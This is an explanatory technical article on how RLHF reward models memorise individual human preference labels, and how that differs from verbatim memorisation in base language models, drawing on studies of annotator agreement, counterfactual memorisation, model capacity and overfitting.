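# How reward models memorise human preference data, and how this differs from memorisation in base language models

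## Reward models, preference pairs and where the labels come from

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers of chat models use it as a stand-in for human judges. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the chat model on far more responses, which no person reads. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

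Like any large network, a reward model can store pieces of its training data instead of learning rules that carry over to new cases. This is better known in base language models, which have only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. They store text and can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word. A reward model, which outputs a number instead of text, can store which response was preferred in particular comparisons.

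### From one comparison to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two replies, with a label recording which reply was chosen and which was rejected. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user types "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply begins "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", and the other begins "Remember that healing takes time". The paper describes two hypothetical groups of users, one that wants the first kind of reply and another that wants the second. If a person reads both replies and picks the second, the label marks that one as chosen and the first as rejected.

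To train on such pairs, developers convert a language model into a reward model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that turns the list at the end of the response into a single score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the new layer random starting values. Its first scores were therefore meaningless, but the rest of the network kept what it had already learned about language. They had first trained the base model to imitate human-written summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning that most later work has kept.

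Training then needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

p(chosen over rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the reply the person chose, "healing takes time", a score of 1.2 and the reply about faith 0.4. The score gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a probability of 69% to the person's choice. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.37. If an update widens the gap to 2.0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the person had chosen the other reply, the same starting scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and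 a loss of 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores the opposite way.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label as well as any other pair with the same difference. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their finished model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

In the last stage, the chat model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

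R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of response y given prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model the policy started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

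If the reward model generalises from the single label on the pair about grief, the policy will tend to offer secular comfort to everyone who mentions a loss.

### Why a label is weak evidence

A base language model trained on a twenty-token sentence makes twenty predictions, each with tens of thousands of possible answers. A preference label records only which of two whole responses was preferred, so it carries at most one bit of information. The replies about grief differ in religious content, but real pairs usually differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy as well, and the label doesn't show which of these differences decided the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, calls this a fundamental flaw in the design of such datasets.

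The label is also relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some projects ask annotators to rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, then reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

Preference data also has little repetition. The grammar and many of the facts in a sentence of web text recur in many other sentences, so one writer's mistake has little influence on a base model. Most preference labels can't be checked against other data in this way. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, because labelling a new pair seemed a better use of an annotator's time than relabelling an old one.

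### How often people agree

When several labellers in the Reddit project judged the same comparison, they agreed with each other 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed among themselves about as often (73%, give or take 4 points, on the subset where they compared notes), so careless contractors probably don't explain the disagreement. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. More recently, *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports slightly higher agreement, approaching 80% between human annotators on 300 random samples.

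Very different datasets can have an agreement rate of 72%. Every pair could divide people 83 to 17, since two random people would then agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72. People could also be unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the other 56%. In the first dataset, about one label in six goes against the majority, and a few more labels per pair would show which ones. In the second, more than half of the labels are random, and no number of extra labels would settle those pairs. In both cases, a reward model that reproduces every training label has learned something besides what most people prefer.

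People are not fully consistent with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied assistants that remember facts about their users. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample was very small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so the overall rate may not carry over to other tasks. As one would expect, strong preferences were more stable than weak ones, and the researchers therefore left the weak ones out of their modelling experiments.

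### Mistakes and differences of taste

An annotator may disagree with the majority by mistake or because they have different preferences, and the dataset records both cases identically. A tired annotator might miss a factual error or click the wrong reply, and would answer differently if asked again. A religious annotator who prefers a reply about faith has made no error and would choose it again.

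Labelling mistakes and real disagreements call for opposite treatment. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of mistakes. In the Reddit project, a majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels. But when people disagree about how to reply to a grieving person, a majority vote would discard the smaller group's preferences.

How much disagreement belongs to each kind depends on the task. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from things one of them had overlooked, though some of the rise may have come from deference or from the group settling on a common standard. But they were comparing summaries, and a summary comes close to having a right answer, since it either reports the post faithfully or doesn't. In open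 conversation, by contrast, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found that preferences differed even among people who had independently asked practically the same question. These participants included seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 people in five countries chose between replies written to express different values, and opinion varied widely within every country.

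Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that even this division is too coarse. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they distinguish genuine preferences from three other things that an annotator's answer may contain. The first is a non-attitude, where the person has no view and answers because the task demands it. The second is a preference the person makes up on the spot from whatever stands out. The third is a measurement fault, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Asking people twice would not reveal that fault, since each annotator may give the same answer both times.

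Their data give some reason to worry about the inconsistent answers. Across two datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unclear whether such labels should be discarded. Stiennon and colleagues tried several filters, and most of them made the reward model less accurate. Even keeping the labels that annotators gave with low confidence improved accuracy. Noisy labels about summaries may hold more usable information than noisy labels about harm.

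*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward-model scores correlate substantially less with average human ratings when annotators disagree or when the two responses are of similar quality. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

The main evidence on memorisation in reward models comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026). To their knowledge, it is the first study specifically on this subject. They trained reward models on two public datasets that link every label to the person who gave it.

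For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and country, how often they used language models, and which qualities they wanted in one. They also described their values in free text. Then they held up to about six conversations, some on any topic and others on something personal or controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the system stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. Every later turn offered two candidate replies, both from the highest-rated model.

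Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment partly to address a weakness they saw in PRISM. PRISM's 21 models come from different companies, but their replies reflect much the same values, so a participant with traditional views might never see a reply that suits them, and no label could then reveal that preference. For the new dataset, they prompted a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write several replies at once that represent diverse values. Annotators picked the best of four replies and gave written reasons for 44% of comparisons. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, which shows directly how opinion divides on those prompts. The full dataset has 3,603 annotators in five countries. Verhoeven and colleagues used a balanced, English-only part of it.

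| As used in the memorisation study | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,396, from 38 countries | about 770, from India and the United States |
| Source of responses | 21 models in the first turn, then the winner | one model throughout |
| What the user gives | a rating from 1 to 100 for each response | a choice of one response out of four |
| Strength of preference | difference between two ratings | no direct record |
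| Turns | 27,200 | 45,800 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Items of information per user | 77 | 28 |

The pair counts overstate the number of separate judgments. In Community Alignment, one choice out of four replies yields three pairs, all with the same winner, and no information about how the three losers compare. In PRISM, four different ratings yield six pairs, each with a user margin, which is the difference between the two ratings. A reward model trained on PRISM could learn to favour one model's style regardless of what the reply contains, because the candidates in the first turn of a conversation may come from models with recognisably different writing habits. It could not learn this from Community Alignment, where the same model wrote every candidate.

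After training on the comparison in which the person picked "Remember that healing takes time", a reward model may score that reply higher because it has learned a regularity, for instance that people who mention no religion tend to want secular comfort. That would give it some chance of predicting what a stranger will choose. Or it may have stored the result of this one comparison, which would not help it predict the stranger's choice. The score gap on the training pair can be identical in both cases, so accuracy on the training data cannot distinguish them. Verhoeven and colleagues instead compared models trained with a pair to models trained without it, to find out whether a reward model has learned what people prefer or just how these people answered on these pairs.

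## What memorisation means in a base language model and in a reward model

### Verbatim memorisation and the extraction test

A base language model has memorised a passage when its weights hold information about that particular passage, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Researchers usually look for this with an extraction test. They give the model the beginning of a passage from a training document (the prefix) and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). The prefix and suffix are commonly 50 tokens each, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). An exact or nearly exact match counts as verbatim memorisation.

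A model's output can match its training data for reasons other than memorisation. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a code model that adds a closing bracket after "range(10", as any competent model would. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that producing a string doesn't by itself prove memorisation, since a model can also complete a sum it has never seen.

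To separate memorisation from good guessing, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, running the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. They used OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training set. They drew 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended, and had the model pick the most probable token at each step. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so good guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With suffixes of 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 0.04%, and it came from a single match that turned out to be text the model had seen.

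A model can also memorise a passage without being likely to output it. Cooper and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.1 70B and four pairs of books. One book in each pair was in the training data, and the other was a later book by the same author. They calculated the probability of each 50-token suffix by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to generate it. After removing quotations from older works, they counted a suffix as memorised if its probability exceeded that of every suffix in the later book. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would probably output only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found practically no memorisation of another of the books, *Killer Instinct*.

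A model can reproduce a very large amount of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting two entire books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, near-verbatim from the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why the test does not work on a reward model

A reward model usually has no layer for producing tokens, so if a researcher gives it the first half of a training response, it returns only a score for that half. The researcher can't check that score against the training data, because the dataset contains no scores.

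The nearest substitute would be to check whether the reward model scores the chosen response in a training pair higher than the rejected one. In the pair about grief, it would pass if it gave the higher score to the reply beginning "Remember that healing takes time". But random guessing would pass half the time, and a model that had learned some general rules would do better. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of its training pairs correctly and 65% of pairs from people whose data it wasn't trained on. Then its success rate on unseen pairs is 72% of its success rate on training pairs, compared with the 24% that Cooper and colleagues found for short suffixes. They could reduce the problem by testing longer suffixes, but a preference label can't be lengthened because it has only two possible values.

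A large gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair doesn't show that a reward model has memorised the label, since a general rule can produce the same gap. Comparing training pairs with unseen ones gives only an average for the dataset, not which labels the model has memorised. To find that out, researchers have to compare how models trained with and without a pair score it.

### Counterfactual memorisation

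This approach is called counterfactual memorisation (CM), and it also works for text. Pappu and colleagues count a piece of code as memorised if a model trained on it produces the target from the prompt and a control model trained without it does not. A closing bracket that the control model also produces doesn't count. The output can differ from the target by up to one edit per ten units of length. Training a separate control model for every example would take far too much compute, so they used one control trained on none of the examples they were testing.

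For preference pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues measure a difference in degree:

CM = TM − TG

Training memorisation (TM) for a preference pair is the average probability that reward models trained on the pair assign to the person's choice. Testing generalisation (TG) is the same average for models trained without the pair. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the two responses' scores into this probability. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, and each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five.

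The three pairs below are invented. The last column shows the score gaps calculated from the probabilities, assuming for simplicity that all the models in a group give the same gap.

| Invented pair | TM | TG | CM | Score gap without the pair → with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies to a grieving person | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.85 → 2.20 |
| A correct sum and a wrong one | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 2.94 → 3.89 |
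| Two opinions about a tax | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.85 → −0.62 |

Models trained without the grief pair predict that the person will choose the wrong reply, while models trained on it predict the right one with fairly high confidence. The models trained on it have probably stored the label, or something specific to this person. Models get the sum right without having seen it, so they don't need to store it. They rank the tax pair wrongly even after training on it, perhaps because many similar pairs have the opposite label.

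CM is almost the same for the sum and the tax opinions, although models have learned the answer to the sum and failed to learn the answer for the tax opinions. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse TM and TG separately, and plot each pair on a map with TM on one axis and TG on the other. The sum would lie in the corner where both are high, and the tax pair near the corner where both are low.

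As the last column of the table shows, training on the sum widened its score gap by 0.95, about four times as much as training on the tax pair changed the tax pair's gap. The sum still has the lower CM because its probability was already close to 1, where even a large increase in the gap barely changes the probability.

In the middle of the range, a wider gap raises CM even if the ranking was already correct. Suppose models trained without the grief pair give it a score gap of 0.8, and models trained with it give a gap of 2.0. The probabilities are 0.69 and 0.88, so CM is 0.19. Both groups of models rank the replies correctly, so a measure that only counted correct rankings would give a CM of zero. The extra confidence can still be called memorisation because it comes from training on that person's data, and it changes the scores that a policy would later learn from.

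The measurement is fairly coarse. Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users instead of single pairs, so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from their other choices. Because a PRISM user contributed about 41 pairs on average, the difference between TM and TG includes the effect of the user's other pairs as well as the pair in question. The researchers think this matters little, because CM varied much more among one user's pairs than between users. TG is also an average over only five models. If the probabilities for a pair varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, that average would have a standard error of about 0.09, too large to distinguish the sum's CM from that of the tax pair even if the difference meant something.

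### What reward models inherit from the base model

All 25 models in each set of experiments started from the same language model. A reward model keeps some of what it learned before preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's open Gemma family and the other from Meta's Llama family. When the prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured variations of "Freedom".

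A follow-up test used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to 54 such prompts. It used word lists from psychology for agency (words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words such as "love" and "friends"). When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained language models before any preference training.

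Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then held steady. More data helped, and they estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 preferences or more. But reward models based on Qwen, another family of open models, still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. PRISM has fewer than 58,000 pairs, so reward models trained on it probably keep some leanings of this kind, although the experiments covered only one-word answers and two dimensions of value.

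They also examined two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, and still found a striking gap. The leanings may have lasted because those models keep the base model's token layer and their training includes a term that preserves the ability to generate text. Researchers could run an extraction test on such a layer, but it would test for stored passages rather than stored labels.

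An inherited leaning comes from the pretraining text and not from any preference pair, so it is not label memorisation. It also has little effect on CM. If Llama's leaning towards freedom raises the predicted probability of a certain choice, it does so in models trained with the pair and in models trained without it, so the subtraction removes most of the effect. The same would happen if the pretraining text had included the preference data. A low CM therefore means that including the pair in preference training made little difference, though the model may still have learned the answer from other data.

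Which labels a reward model has to memorise may also depend on its base model. A Gemma-based reward model would assign a lower probability than a Llama-based one to a person choosing "Freedom" over "Love". TG would then be lower for the Gemma-based model, and training would have to change its scores more to fit the label. Verhoeven and colleagues studied only Llama models, in two sizes, so their results can't show whether CM depends on the base model in this way.

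### How much there is to store

| | Base language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict each next token | Score the chosen response above the rejected one |
| What the model may store | Passages of text | Which response a person chose |
| Size of one item | From a short passage to most of a book | At most one bit per label |
| Repetition in the data | Popular passages appear in many documents | Most pairs have one label, which the model sees again only in the next epoch |
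| How storage shows | The model reproduces the passage, or gives it a far higher probability than similar unseen text | The score gap favours the person's choice more than it does in models trained without the pair |
| Who may be harmed | Authors, and people whose private details are in the text | Users of a chat model trained on the distorted scores |

A preference label carries at most one bit, far less than a memorised passage of a novel. In the later books that Cooper and colleagues used for comparison, no 50-token window of the author's own prose had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to about 70 bits (log₂(10²¹) ≈ 70). A model that reliably reproduces such a window must therefore hold at least 70 bits about it, as much as 70 preference labels can carry. PRISM's 57,900 pairs carry at most 57,900 bits, enough for no more than about 830 of these windows, or some 41,000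 tokens of a novel.

The true figure is lower, because pairs from the same ranking depend on one another. Four replies can be ranked in 24 ways, so the six pairs from one ranking together carry at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. In Community Alignment, the three pairs from one choice carry at most 2 bits. Its 45,800 choices therefore carry at most 91,600 bits, a third less than one bit for each of its 137,000 pairs.

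A general rule that predicts 65% of people's choices would only slightly reduce the amount a reward model has to store, because each label still carries about 0.93 bits that the rule doesn't provide. A reward model that fits every label has to get nearly all of that information from the individual pairs.

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a language model can memorise by training GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored information about them. The researchers increased the number of strings until the amount stored stopped growing, which gave an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

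Verhoeven and colleagues, however, froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, with 22.5 million parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token experiment with adapters of the same type. On a very small language model, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on their size and which layers they modified. On the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest type of adapter stored 2.0 bits per trained parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped.

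An experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) is closer to the case of preference labels. Song and Ye trained small transformers from scratch on short inputs with random labels. The models only had to learn the labels, not reproduce the inputs, and they stored about 0.785 bits of label information per parameter.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 22.5 million parameters | Compared with 57,900 bits |
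|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, whole models | 3.6 | 81 million bits | 1,400 times |
| Tan and colleagues, adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 45 million bits | 780 times |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 17.7 million bits | 305 times |

The adapter could store PRISM's labels hundreds of times over on any of these estimates. The training objective also gave the PRISM models some information about how strongly people preferred their choice, through a user margin with four levels. This could add at most 2 bits per pair, tripling the total to about 1% of the lowest capacity estimate.

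The calculation leaves out the capacity a network needs to match each stored label to its pair. Singling out one pair among 57,900 takes about 16 bits, so storing an identifier with every label would take about a million bits in all, which is still only 6% of the lowest estimate. Song and Ye's experiment already accounts for some of this capacity, because their models also had to tell the inputs apart. But those inputs were four tokens long, whereas the texts in the PRISM study ran to as many as 1,400 tokens. Longer texts may be harder to process, but they also differ from one another in more ways, and a pretrained network already represents many of those differences.

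A network with enough capacity to store something may still need many epochs to do so. Song and Ye found that memorisation took longer the more of its capacity a model had to use. Even at the easiest end of the range they studied, their fitted curve gives about 15 epochs to learn 99% of the random labels, while Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models for three. But pretrained networks may memorise faster. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in an adapter's training data and trained it for three epochs. The adapter retained 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 of one that appeared four times and 23.8 of one that appeared 16 times. A network that can keep 4.5 bits after three exposures could plausibly keep a single preference label, though the adapter was learning to write out an answer rather than to rank two responses.

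It is also unclear whether a network with this much spare capacity will use it to memorise. Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on real text memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised specific examples less as they learned general patterns. If reward models behaved the same way, PRISM's labels would never come close to filling the adapter, and nothing would push it towards general rules. But Song and Ye, who studied division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around at a fixed value, like the hours on a clock), found that small models with ample room to memorise the answers still learned the general rule straight away when doing so was faster than memorising. Unlike modular division, preferences have no exact rule that fits every example, because people disagree, so a reward model that keeps lowering its training loss must eventually store some labels.

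### When memorising helps

*Does learning require memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that a model may need to store individual examples to generalise well. Many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types of case and a great many rare ones. A training set may contain just one example of a rare type, and the model can't tell whether that example represents a type that will come up again or is a one-off or a labelling mistake. If the model ignores every example that fits no general pattern, it will fail on all the rare types, which together may make up a considerable share of future cases. Storing the odd examples is therefore the better policy. Some of them will be worthless, but the true one-offs will hardly ever come up again, so storing them does little harm.

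An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 comparisons, and 10,000 rare types of question each account for one question in 50,000. Together, these types make up 20% of all questions. By chance, about 3,700 of them will appear exactly once in the training data, and those 3,700 will account for about 7.4% of future questions. A model that learned nothing from single examples would be right about half the time on those questions. If storing the examples made it right every time, its overall accuracy would rise by about 3.7 percentage points.

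The gain from memorising a preference label is likely to be smaller, because other people may not share the preference. In the Reddit project of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. If a memorised label predicted another person's choice that often, the gain in the example would fall from 3.7 points to 1.6. It would be zero on questions that divide people evenly.

The argument also depends on future cases of the same type being similar enough to the stored one for the same answer to apply. If the task is to name birds in photographs, another photograph of a rare species will show much the same bird and have the same label. A preference label records only that one reply was preferred to another, and later comparisons will usually involve different replies. For the label to help with those comparisons, the model must have linked it to some feature of the winning reply,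 and a single label doesn't show which feature to use.

Feldman's argument therefore applies best to rare questions with a right answer. Suppose one pair in the dataset concerns the dose of an unusual veterinary drug, and the person chose the reply with the correct figure. A reward model that stores this can recognise the same figure in new replies, and almost everyone would want it to. The argument is much weaker for a question such as whether God exists. A religious participant's choice may predict what other religious people would choose, but a pooled reward model has no information about who is asking, so it gives one score for everybody.

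Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious comparisons and memorise the difficult ones, including those that involve subtle differences or controversial topics. Feldman's argument only partly supports this, because difficult comparisons are not necessarily rare and their labels may be unreliable. In the small repeat test described earlier, people often changed their weak preferences within three days, so a memorised label for such a preference would poorly predict even the same person's later choice.

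## How training on single comparisons leads a reward model to memorise labels

### Why the score gap keeps growing

The usual training loss is −log σ(score gap) for every preference pair, whether or not the label is worth storing. Its derivative with respect to the gap is −σ(−gap), so each training step pushes the gap wider with a strength of σ(−gap). This is also the probability the model still assigns to the response the person rejected.

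| Score gap | Probability of the person's choice | Strength of the push, σ(−gap) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The push never reaches zero. Once the model ranks a pair correctly, its accuracy on that pair can't improve, but widening the gap still lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it, though more and more slowly. If every update widened the gap by exactly the strength of the push, the gap would take about 8 updates to grow from 0 to 2, another 50 or so to reach 4, and another 350 to reach 6.

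Unless developers add a penalty, only conflicting labels can stop the reward gap from growing. Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two replies and 731 of them prefer the first. Their labels push its lead up with a total strength of 731 × σ(−lead), while the other 269 labels push it down with a total strength of 269 × σ(lead). These cancel when the lead is 1, where the model's predicted probability matches the 73% of people who chose the first reply. If only one person compares the replies, no label opposes theirs, and the loss keeps falling as the lead of their preferred reply grows.

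The loss of a base language model has the same property, since the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. But many phrases in web text recur with different continuations, which keeps the model from becoming certain of any one continuation. A passage is easiest to memorise when the training data contains many copies of it or when its wording is distinctive, as it is in almost every preference pair.

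Some developers add the user margin to the loss, which makes the push σ(margin − gap). With a margin of 1, the push at a gap of 2 is 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training widens the gap further on pairs where the person had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues used margins between 0 and 1 for PRISM. The formula in their paper has the opposite sign, which would weaken the push on those pairs. This is probably a mistake, because the Llama 2 recipe they followed subtracts the margin from the gap.

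### Three options and one unlucky label

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a small example of how much a single label can distort a reward model. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 wins each comparison with probability σ(1), about 0.73.

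The 1,000 comparisons between options 1 and 2 put their fitted reward gap close to its true value of 1. Option 3 appears in only one comparison, against option 1, which is too few to estimate its reward. Option 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, and the fitted gap between the two then grows without limit, so the model ranks them correctly but with far too much confidence. If option 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, its fitted reward goes to infinity and the model ranks it above option 1, the best option, because of one label in 1,001.

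Their Theorem 2.2 generalises this. For any dataset size n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which fitting the labels completely has at least a 9% chance of making the expected loss on new comparisons exceed that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, comparisons between options 1 and 3 make up a fraction 1/n of the total. The dataset then has at least a 36% chance of containing exactly one such comparison, and option 3 wins it more than 26% of the time. Multiplying the two gives just over 9%.

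The theorem depends on training running to the end. Suppose n is 1,000 and training stops when option 3's score is 10 higher than option 1's. New comparisons of these two options will then have a very high loss, but they are so rare that the average loss rises by only about 0.007, from a minimum of about 0.58. A policy that maximises the score would do worse much sooner. Zhu and colleagues also simulated problems of this kind with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options. The loss on new comparisons rose as training went on, but they used only one random seed.

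More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because developers add new prompts with new responses, so the number of unknown rewards grows along with the number of labels. A standard result, which Zhu and colleagues state as their Theorem 2.1, is that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, but this assumes that the options and the frequency of each comparison stay fixed.

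If the reward for each response in PRISM could be set independently, the labels would never conflict, because one person rated each set of responses and a person's ratings can always be put in order. All the reward gaps could then grow without limit at the same time. Almost every comparison in such a dataset is like the single comparison of options 1 and 3, rather than the 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2.

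### How far shared features help

A neural network calculates rewards from features of the text, and different responses share many of these features. The theorem instead assumes that each response has its own reward, which can be set independently of the others.

In the best case, this solves the problem completely. Suppose option 1 is a secular reply to a grieving person, options 2 and 3 are both about faith, and the model can't detect any other difference. It has to give options 2 and 3 the same score, so all 1,001 comparisons are used to estimate a single gap, between that score and option 1's. The unlucky label lowers the fitted gap from 1.000 to 0.996.

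Real replies always differ in some way. Option 3 might name a hymn that no other reply mentions. Only one pair pushes the weights that respond to this hymn, so no other label opposes the push. The general rule puts option 3 behind by 1 but the label puts it ahead, so the push starts with a strength of σ(1), or 0.73. The gap therefore still grows without limit, but more slowly than with free rewards. In a linear model, if the hymn accounts for 1% of the squared distance between the features of the two replies, fitting the label takes about 100 times as long.

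More generally, if a network can fit all the pairs' labels at once, no finite set of weights minimises the loss. The capacity estimates in the previous section suggest that even a small adapter can fit all the labels in PRISM. Sharing features therefore delays memorisation but does not prevent it, and how much the model memorises depends on when training stops.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies. Each model saw the data once, in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average score was still lower for the reply labelled as preferred than for the rejected one, so one epoch had left about a quarter of the labels unfitted. Verhoeven and colleagues continued five of their PRISM runs to ten epochs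 and concluded from the training loss that those models had memorised every sample.

Zhu and colleagues partly explain why stopping early works. They prove that if all options start with equal rewards, a single training step on the whole dataset changes each option's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example with the unlucky label, this balance is typically +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3. Option 1 is still far ahead after the step because the single comparison gives option 3 only one win. The result applies only loosely to real training, where one epoch consists of thousands of steps on small batches and the later steps start from unequal rewards.

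Shared features can also spread a mistake to other responses. When every response has its own free reward, the mistake about option 3 affects only option 3. But a network that gives this reply a high score because it names a hymn will probably give higher scores to other replies that name hymns, including replies it has never seen. Memorising a label can therefore reduce accuracy on new pairs.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with neural networks of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used the prompts and replies from HH-RLHF but replaced the human labels. A larger reward model scored the replies, and they drew each label at random, using the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for those scores. The loss on test pairs began to rise after one to two epochs. Random variation in the labels was therefore enough to cause overfitting, even without annotator fatigue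 or differences of taste between people.

### The ceiling test

People disagree about which response is better, which limits how accurately a model can predict labels it has not seen. The best strategy for such a model is to pick the more popular response in every pair. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most c, the average across pairs of the share of people who would choose the more popular response. If a reward model's training accuracy is clearly above c, the excess must come from fitting the labels of those particular pairs.

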